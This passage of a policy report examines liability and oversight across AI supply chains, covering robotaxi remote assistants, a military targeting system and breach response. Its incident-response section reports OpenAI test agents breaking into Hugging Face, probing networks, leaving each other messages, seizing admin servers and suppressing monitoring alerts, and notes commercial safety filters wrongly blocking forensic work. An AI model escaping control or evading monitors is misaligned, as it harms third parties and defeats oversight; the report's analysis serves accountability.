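The new Product Liability Directive survived and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Like the UK's 1987 Act, it makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence, but it expressly includes software. Suppose the fall alarm misses a fall in a care home in Belgium because of a defective update, and the resident breaks her hip. She can claim from the alarm's maker, which cannot argue that the alarm was sound when first sold, because the directive holds manufacturers responsible for updates under their control. If the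 case is too technical for her to prove a defect, the court can presume one if she shows that it is likely.

She might also have a claim against the model developer, since the directive covers makers of defective components. She would have to show that the model itself was defective, which is difficult if its developer never offered it for detecting falls. The care home is not a manufacturer, so any claim against it depends on Belgian law.

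Under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The companies can still divide the cost among themselves, as under Dalton v Angus. A manufacturer may agree in advance not to recover anything from a small company that supplied defective software. The model developer's liability cap may therefore determine whether the alarm's maker can afford to pay the resident.

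This does little for the job applicants, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination alone. They have a better claim against companies in the deployment chain under EU equality law, where the Court of Justice held in Dekker (1990) that an employer can be fully liable for discrimination without being at fault. American applicants may also be able to sue the vendor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Mobley v Workday, in which a California federal court in 2024 let a rejected applicant pursue a claim that the company screening applications had acted as the employers' agent.

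### Duties without knowledge or control

Critics object that the law makes companies answer for risks they can neither see nor control. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why the company using a system may not know its risks. Suppliers keep some of what they know confidential, and some suppliers create risks without realising it. Other risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. The hiring tool's fault could easily have arisen this way. The model developer may have made its model better at spotting inconsistencies in documents after the vendor had told the tool to favour reliable candidates. Together these choices would penalise anyone with a gap in their CV, and neither company would have found the fault by checking its own work.

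The paper argues that regulators should extend the rules to cover suppliers more fully, in proportion to what each knows and can prevent, while the company using the AI remains primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, but this conclusion does not obviously favour a large supplier.

AI agents, which can take a series of actions on their own, make the problem worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a stable system and clearly separate roles for the companies around it. An agent that searches for candidates, interviews them and rejects most before a reviewer logs on fits neither assumption. The paper also argues that making providers disclose more is unlikely to be enough when responsibility is spread over many companies.

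Much of Article 26 demands little technical knowledge. An employer can switch off a hiring tool that marks down disabled applicants without understanding why it does so. The employer chose the tool, knows which jobs it is filling, and can refuse to buy from a vendor that will not answer questions. Dividing the duty according to each company's knowledge would also let each company assume that another had checked, as the companies at Grenfell did.

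That is a good defence of making the chain answerable, but it does not explain how anyone in the chain would notice the fault. The code of practice deals with this more realistically within a model developer. Its Commitment 8, the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a developer to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. A deployer need only give its overseers "necessary support", which is not defined.

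The chain could cheaply close part of the gap by testing the tool after every update. It could give the tool a hundred pairs of invented applications, identical except that one in each pair has a two-year gap, and compare the rankings. A contractor could run the test because it requires no access to the model and no real applicant's medical history. The vendor would have to tell the chain when it changes the tool, and its contract would have to allow the test.

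## Human oversight: remote staff for driverless taxis, and a military targeting system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override or stop a high-risk system, but the Act does not say where those people should work or who should employ them. The staff who help driverless taxis may work thousands of miles from the car, and some work for contractors.

American companies said little about these staff until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven developers of driverless cars and trucks. Markey (2026) complained to Waymo, which provides more than 400,000 paid rides a week, that the industry had not even told the public whether the staff were in the United States. The next day Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of them were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers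 for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven companies, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), answered in letters that Markey's office published.

### What remote staff can see and do

When a Waymo car meets something confusing, such as an oddly parked lorry, it sends a question to a pool of *remote assistants*. One looks at the scene, answers within seconds and returns to the pool. The assistant may suggest a path around the lorry, but the car's software decides whether to take it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants do not watch cars continuously. The company told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies.

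Other companies work in much the same way. Zoox's staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see the car's planned next move. Motional's staff see video from the outside cameras but do not see the cabin.

Tesla gives its staff more control. They can talk to passengers, unlock the doors, reboot the system and nudge the car a short distance. As a last resort they can drive it themselves at up to 10 mph, according to Tesla's letter. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but in February 2026 the company said nobody had used it outside training.

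Most of this human oversight is narrow because the car's software determines when a person is consulted. A person can help when the software is uncertain whether a road is closed, for example, but if it makes an error with high confidence, no one is alerted until an incident occurs. Someone else therefore has to monitor the cars by checking the logs for mistakes the software did not flag.

### Contractors in the Philippines

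Tesla and Aurora use only their own employees as remote assistants, all in the United States. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, where outside vendors oversee them under Waymo's direct supervision. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a specialist team in the US deals with collisions, the police and towing, and that only this team can move a stopped car. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

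*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo's overseas staffing on several grounds. The assistants in the Philippines hold local driving licences and have not passed an American test. Their connection is slower, with a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 at Waymo's American centres. The report also warns of cybersecurity risks and says that overseas centres may be subject to foreign laws instead of American security and data-protection requirements. Waymo says it encrypts the connection and has its assistants work on company-managed devices, but these measures do not determine which country's law applies.

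The point about licences is reasonable, though Waymo says it trains these assistants on local road rules. The delay matters less, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to someone who takes several seconds to study a picture. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote advice.

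The report's most useful finding is that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo called its figure a trade secret. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company's remote staff handle a few odd cases or make up for software that isn't ready.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student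 Passengers* (2026).

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The incident casts doubt on that, as his office says, because a car that requests help when its software cannot determine whether the lights are flashing has little with which to check the answer.

The incident is poor evidence against using overseas staff, however. In the report, the senator asks whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame, but the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, with a faster connection than overseas staff have, and still got a simple question wrong. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus.

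In this case the car was acting safely until a person's answer led it to do otherwise. Remote assistance usually exists to get a stopped car moving again, so a careless answer tends to make the car move when it should wait. Waymo could have required a second opinion before any car passed a possible school bus, or kept the car still until the bus had left. A vendor supplying the staff would not normally make these decisions about the service's design.

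### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, an average of one for every 43. Assistants do not have their own groups of cars, and Waymo would not disclose the ratios it uses for planning.

A pool like this works well when cars need help at different times. Suppose each car requests help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The fleet then creates 25 hours of work an hour, which 25 assistants could do if the requests came evenly. But if a power cut makes half the fleet request help at once, 70 assistants have 1,500 requests to answer, and the last car waits more than ten minutes.

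When a blackout put out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. City dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better.

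A vendor that is paid for each question it answers has no reason to keep fifty extra people on duty in case of a blackout. The taxi company would have to pay separately for that spare capacity and test it.

### Who is answerable in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the company that makes the car or its software, is answerable for how the car drives. If a journey has no responsible person in the vehicle, a *licensed operator* is answerable for detecting and dealing with problems on the way. One company can hold both roles. Much of the detail depends on regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

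Under the Act, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A company therefore cannot get authorisation for a car that is safe only because a remote worker is ready to brake. Remote staff may help with a blocked road, but the car must be able to handle sudden hazards, such as a child running into the road, without them.

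The Act's basic scheme does not require either company to use its own employees. The authorised entity could hire a firm to test its software, and the operator could hire a remote centre in another country, subject to the terms of its licence. Each would still be accountable to the regulator, which can impose fines and withdraw permission to operate. The authorised entity must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally, so using a reputable contractor should not excuse it if the contractor writes a faulty update.

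Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the injured person. That person does not have to prove that anyone was careless, or find out whether the cause was the software, the operator or an overseas contractor. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible.

### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The department calls them the most comprehensive in the country in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules distinguish a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives advice. Both need training and a driving licence, and both must be able to immobilise the car. The department has confirmed that a foreign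 licence is enough, so the work can be done abroad.

Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer that provides remote support to meet the staffing rules and to show through insurance, a bond or its own funds that it can pay for the accidents its cars cause. A January 2026 draft of the testing rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), let the department refuse a permit if a contractor's conduct made the cars an unreasonable risk.

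| Job | Can a contractor do it? | Answerable in Britain | Answerable in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the driving software safe | Yes | Authorised self-driving entity | Manufacturer |
| Helping a car that is stuck | Yes, including from abroad | Licensed operator | Manufacturer |
| Taking calls from police and firefighters | Yes | Licensed operator, under its licence terms | Manufacturer, which must answer within 30 seconds |
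| Paying an injured pedestrian | No | The car's insurer first | Whoever is liable, and the manufacturer must prove it can pay |

Californian passengers might also argue that a robotaxi company owes them a carrier's non-delegable duty, as Uber's passengers have.

California's enforcement is uneven. Since the blackout, the department has gained the power to cut a company's fleet, hours or territory without banning it altogether. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty, and the company passes it on to the department. Manufacturers must report each time a car stranded in a traffic lane has to be retrieved or driven away by a person. They don't have to report ordinary requests for advice, so the state will not automatically get the figure that the companies refused to give Markey.

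### What a person needs in order to oversee

To oversee a system effectively, a person needs information, time, skill, the authority to stop it, and confidence that stopping it will not get them into trouble. A contract can provide for much of this, but it cannot ensure that all of it exists in practice.

The system's design mostly determines what information remote staff receive. A yes-or-no question about a school bus directs the assistant to one detail, whereas a live view that includes the car's intended path might have led the assistant in Michigan to notice the children. A contract can give a vendor's staff access to that view, but it cannot make the system report uncertainty that it does not detect.

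Contracts set the time allowed for review more directly than anything else, as with the hiring tool's fifteen-second reviews. Waymo judges its remote assistants on both speed and accuracy. Speed is useful when a car is blocking a junction, but the two measures conflict when an assistant ought to look again.

A company can also train its staff to be skilled, at least at first. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days, and Waymo makes its assistants requalify every six months. Keeping the skill is harder once software does most of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards.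 Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so something else may have caused the drop, but its size is a good reason to make overseers practise without the software.

It is easy to give staff formal authority to intervene. California requires that remote assistants be able to immobilise a car, and a supermarket could let its agency's reviewers suspend the hiring tool. Whether staff would use that authority depends on what happens to them afterwards. Waymo removes an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, until the assistant has retrained. This protects passengers from assistants who have misunderstood the job, but it could also discourage assistants from reporting near misses. Aurora bans retaliation against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns.

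A company could extend that protection to a vendor's staff by paying the vendor for time lost to stoppages and promising not to hold reasonable stoppages against it. The promise offers less protection if the vendor's contract is up for renewal each year, because the company can then choose another vendor without giving a reason.

### How well people catch AI errors

Even people with training and time often accept a wrong answer from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others.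 If the errors caused the whole difference, the gap on the three altered cases was about 23 points.

The trial shows that people can still be affected by AI's weaknesses after taking a course on them. It was small and had no group working without AI, so it does not show that doctors would do better alone.

Shaw and Nave ran larger experiments with members of the public, described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Across three studies, 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. In the first study, compared with people working alone, those with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing improved their scores, but wrong advice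 still lowered them.

Small burdens on reviewers can also weaken oversight. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. An agency that makes reviewers fill in a form to reject a ranking, but lets them approve it with one click, unintentionally discourages them from rejecting it. In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

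None of the participants was supervising a taxi, and brain teasers are a poor substitute for street traffic. But the experiments probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in practice, because the researchers supplied wrong answers often. A good commercial system may be wrong once in several hundred cases, and people generally get worse at spotting faults as the faults become rarer.

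A company can test how well its own overseers perform. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray pictures and record how many the screeners catch. The care home could do the same by asking its monitoring centre to review old footage of falls mixed in with the live alerts. If operators caught only 14 of 20 falls, the home would know that they were missing nearly a third. A contract can require such tests and set a minimum score, and the home should choose the footage itself.

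### The moral crumple zone

It is easy to blame a person who fails to catch a machine's error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

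One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over just when their speed readings had become unreliable.

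In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin treats the case as a moral crumple zone, because people who watch a reliable machine for hours predictably stop paying attention.

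Htin goes too far in suggesting that blaming the driver absolved the system's design. Uber settled with the victim's family, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture as well as the driver. The driver was at fault for watching television at the wheel, but Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, which made a lapse more likely and left nobody to notice it. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable.

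Contracts can also create a crumple zone. If the agency had to indemnify the supermarket for every bad ranking that a reviewer approved, it would pay for errors that the vendor's software made and that the supermarket's fifteen-second limit prevented anyone from catching. Making the agency pay only for failures it controls, such as sending untrained reviewers, would be fairer and give better incentives.

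Under Britain's 2024 Act, someone in the driving seat of an authorised car generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives itself. This protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and gives them enough time to do so. Remote assistants have no equivalent protection. In Austin, investigators could easily attribute the whole incident to one person in Michigan who typed "No", although Waymo chose the question, the staffing and the rule that let the car move on a single answer.

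### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

A driverless taxi company records every session, so it can look up what its remote assistants did. The supplier of an AI model may have no record of how a customer's staff use the model.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence,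 Stale Imagery*.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

The two statements are compatible, but together they show how little a supplier may know. Amodei could describe the rule that a person decides, but not how it worked in this case. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on each, since many teams may have worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets months earlier. To judge the oversight, Anthropic would need to know how long reviewers had, how old their images were and how often they rejected a recommendation.

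A model developer can make human approval a condition of sale, but it can't check compliance if the customer keeps the records secret. It could ask for summary figures instead, such as the typical review time and the share of recommendations that reviewers rejected. A military customer may refuse even that, for fear of revealing how it operates. Inspectors with security clearance could then examine the records and tell the developer only whether the customer had met the condition.

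## Incident response: the Capita breach and the attack on Hugging Face

Incident response begins when monitoring and human oversight have failed to prevent harm. Its four stages are detecting, containing, reporting and repairing. A company can hire help with all of these, but the people with the information may then work for a different organisation from the people with the power to act.

Two cyberattacks illustrate the problem. In 2023 hackers stole personal data that Capita, a British outsourcing firm, held for hundreds of pension schemes. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

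### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, a Capita employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Eight minutes later the company's security software raised a high-priority alert, according to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The alert was in plain English, identified the computer and included instructions for responding. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but its staff did not isolate the computer until 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert.

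By then the attacker no longer needed the first computer, having taken over an administrator's account within four and a half hours. On 29 and 30 March the attacker copied almost a terabyte of data, and on 31 March locked Capita out of many of its own systems. The stolen files contained data on 6,656,037 people. Some files included bank details, passport scans, health information or criminal records. The ICO concluded that the theft would probably not have happened if Capita had isolated the first computer within an hour, or even within four hours.

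Capita often had only one security analyst on a shift, while the ICO thought three would be typical for a company of its size. Since November 2022 the team had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of high-priority alerts. Capita blamed an unusually busy month, but the team had done worse in December and January, when it received far fewer alerts. Senior managers knew about the problem and had approved money to fix it two months before the attack.

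Capita objected that the one-hour target was an internal ambition and that some of its client contracts set no response times. The ICO looked at ten of Capita's contracts, and those it could read through the redactions made Capita responsible for security. Capita's defence should worry its clients, because a pension scheme with no response time in its contract depended on Capita to respond to alerts but had no contractual assurance that it would do so the same day.

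The ICO first proposed fines of £45 million. Capita admitted the breaches and settled for £14 million, or about £2.10 for each person affected. The parent company paid £8 million and the pensions subsidiary £6 million. Data protection law puts security duties directly on contractors, so the ICO could fine Capita itself, whereas the banking regulators had no enforcement powers over TSB's supplier, Sabis. Capita warned that fining outsourcing firms would raise prices for their clients. The ICO thought that risk remote, and a price rise would have been worthwhile if it had paid for a second analyst.

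### How the news reached pension scheme members

Under data protection law, the trustees of a pension scheme are *controllers*, because they decide what happens to members' data, and a contractor like Capita is a *processor*. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, but the controller is responsible for telling the regulator, and also the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk. Guidance from European regulators treats a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has told it, so the controller's deadline for reporting may not start until then.

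Capita was also a controller, mainly of its own employees' data, and it reported the attack to the ICO on 31 March, the day it realised what had happened. This report did not fulfil the trustees' duties. They had to find out whether the thieves had taken their members' records, and only Capita could tell them. One of the 325 affected clients was USS, the pension scheme for university staff. Capita told USS on 11 May, 41 days after discovering the attack, and USS began telling its members the next day, according to its *Response to the report from the Information Commissioner's Office*. USS also reported the attack to the ICO itself, according to its *Capita cyber incident hub*.

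Some of this delay was unavoidable, since Capita had to search a mass of disorganised files for names and match them to schemes. Even in January 2024, it put the number of people affected through its work for clients at 2.9 million. By September it had corrected this to 6 million because the earlier figure left out the pensions business.

The Pensions Regulator's *Capita cyber security incident* (2024) advises trustees not to wait for such investigations to finish if there is a reasonable chance that their members' data is at risk. The regulator has no direct power over administrators like Capita, so it approached the trustees instead, emailing contacts at 324 schemes on 20 April. The trustees had to decide whether to report to the ICO, write to members, warn them about scams and watch for suspicious requests to transfer pensions.

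Capita caused much of the delay, but some schemes added to it. The regulator could not reach certain trustees promptly because their contact details were out of date. Others rewrote the template letter that Capita had prepared with the regulator's help, or hired another company to send it. Capita still held data for schemes that had left it years before, so some trustees had to respond to a breach at a company they no longer used.

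### Hugging Face finds the intruders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face later wrote that the agents had spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure.

Hugging Face's own AI tools had detected the intrusion. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, the tools reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions within hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face removed the intruders, closed the holes they had used and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. The attacking agents had opened five customer datasets while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

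OpenAI was running the test itself, on its own experimental models, so no outsourcing was involved. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems, but only OpenAI could stop the test that was producing them.

According to the timeline in OpenAI's August technical report, the company had learned of the break-in by 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had taken any OpenAI data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's own network. At 17:37, staff began stopping the test, which they had still not connected with the break-in at Hugging Face.

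The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act. On 27 June an alert led its staff to discover that agents in the same kind of test were probing its network and leaving one another messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They shut the server down and blocked the methods the agents had used, but testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant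 the agents' messages were, and accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Because OpenAI kept the work in-house, it had both the information and the power to act, but the people who had the information were not the people who had the power.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the summary of the complaint in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity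 failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state still has to prove these allegations.

The complaint says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, which matches Hugging Face's account. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI's August report says instead that its own alert came first and that the two companies worked out the connection together. This difference bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all. In both versions, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening, and it kept the test running for three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

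OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so Pusateri is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Those disclosures don't show whether OpenAI's own monitoring was good enough.

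### Who has the information and who can act

| Stage | Capita: who knew | Capita: who could act | Hugging Face attack: who knew | Hugging Face attack: who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Capita's analyst on shift | Capita | Hugging Face saw the break-in, and OpenAI saw odd behaviour in its test | Each company on its own network |
| Containing | Capita | Capita | Hugging Face knew what the agents were attacking | Hugging Face could evict the agents, but only OpenAI could stop them |
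| Reporting | Capita knew whose data was missing | Capita, then the trustees | Each company held half of the evidence | OpenAI, once the companies had compared notes |
| Repairing | Capita and its outside experts | Capita, the trustees and the members | Both companies | Both companies, and the makers of the software the agents exploited |

Repair depends on more people than the other stages do. Capita paid for a year of credit monitoring to help members spot fraud, but they had to switch it on. The number who did so was 269,032, equal to about 4% of the people whose data the attacker took. OpenAI could remove a flawed piece of software from its research systems, but JFrog, which made the software, had to fix it for everyone else.

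Hugging Face most needed a direct way to contact OpenAI during containment. A phone number alone would not have been enough, because a victim must first know which company to call. The agents worked through ordinary public web services, so tracing their connections would often have led to some other company. AI developers could run a shared emergency channel where victims send technical traces of an attack and each developer checks them against its own records. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection the same day they compared their evidence.

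Developers might reasonably worry that hoaxers or competitors would use such a channel to interrupt their work. They could require some evidence, such as a server name or a stolen key, before stopping anything. Pausing an internal test for a few hours is much less disruptive than switching off a product that hospitals depend on, so a developer can pause a test on weaker evidence.

Whoever answers must have the authority to stop the system, or be able to wake someone who does. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. As Boone notes, the company reported in October that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts. This makes outside warnings more important, because such agents may not be able to suppress a victim's alerts.

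The same applies to the care home's fall alarm. A daughter who finds her mother on the floor may be the first to know that an update has broken the alarm. The alarm's maker should give families and carers a phone number for reaching an engineer who can withdraw the update from every home.

### Deadlines for reporting

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and EU data protection law | Processor, such as Capita | Its client | Without undue delay |
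| UK and EU data protection law | Controller, such as a pension scheme | The data protection regulator | Without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | The state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

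SB 53 sets a shorter limit of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and developers must report these to law enforcement or another suitable authority. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law applies to a hospital or care home that only uses AI, or to a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Data protection law covers all of these organisations, but only when an incident affects personal data. If a fall alarm stops detecting falls, the failure might not have to be reported under any of these laws. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act may eventually fill part of that gap for high-risk systems.

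All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, which favours companies that are slow to notice. Capita reported to the ICO about 14 hours after the attacker began locking its systems, well within the 72-hour limit, but more than nine days after the first alert. A regulator that checks only the deadline would miss that delay, so it also has to examine how the company monitors its systems, as the ICO did.

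The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness in California's law, SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and its other categories are also narrow. If New York applies a similar definition, its shorter deadline would not apply to an attack like this one.

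OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address the failure to detect the attack, but a developer could monitor well and still tell nobody what it found. Arnold and Llerena argue in Lawfare that the incident shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

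The most useful addition to these laws would be a duty to warn the victim. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to tell an outside company that the developer's agents have broken into its systems. OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July, but a company that feared a lawsuit might have waited for its lawyers. A report to the state within 15 days would not have helped Hugging Face close a security hole that night.

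### Hiring specialist responders

Few organisations can respond to incidents alone. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock (168 hours a week) takes about five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and sickness, and keeping three on duty takes about fifteen. A care home cannot pay for that, but a specialist firm can spread the cost over hundreds of clients. The firm's staff also see more attacks in a month than the home would see in decades. Large companies use specialists too. Microsoft helped Capita recover, Hugging Face hired outside forensic experts, and OpenAI used the security firm CrowdStrike.

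Specialists may well respond faster. The ICO compared 16 other companies that sell security monitoring, which promised to respond to high-priority alerts within 15 minutes to four hours, with an average of just over an hour. Capita's attacker captured the administrator's account 4 hours and 21 minutes after the alert, so even the slowest of these companies would have responded just in time if it had kept its promise.

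Capita aimed to respond within an hour but took 58. It also sold security monitoring to other companies, so a client looking for a specialist could have hired the same team. A client therefore needs to know how often a provider meets its response target, as well as what the target is. The client can also set off a harmless test alert at three in the morning and time the response. The consultancy Crowe recommends that pension schemes' contracts include rights to audit the provider, prompt notice of incidents and joint practice exercises.

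The contract should let the responder take steps such as isolating a laptop before it has reached the client, because waiting for permission loses time whenever nobody at the client is available. Stopping pension payments or turning off a fall alarm can itself cause harm, so the client should keep someone on call to make those decisions.

The contractor should notify trustees within hours of suspecting a breach, even if it cannot yet say whose data is missing. Trustees could then prepare their letters while the contractor searches its files. They should agree the wording and decide who will send the letters before any breach occurs, because both steps delayed schemes in 2023.

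The client also needs access to the responder's findings. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired CrowdStrike, a common arrangement in the United States because it can help keep an investigator's work confidential in later lawsuits. Companies legitimately want frank legal advice, but a pension scheme or a victim like Hugging Face needs to know which data and keys the attacker took. A contract can require the responder to hand over those facts at once while keeping the legal analysis private. If the contractor may have caused the incident, someone else should investigate the cause.

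Responders should test their AI tools in advance as well. Safety controls on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack because they misclassified the evidence as an attempt to cause harm. The company had to run an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers instead. This also kept the stolen passwords in the evidence from being sent to another AI company.

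## Outside assessors at AI companies

Companies usually call in specialist responders after an incident. Since the autumn of 2026, two of the largest model developers have also let outsiders into their offices to examine how they test and monitor their models.

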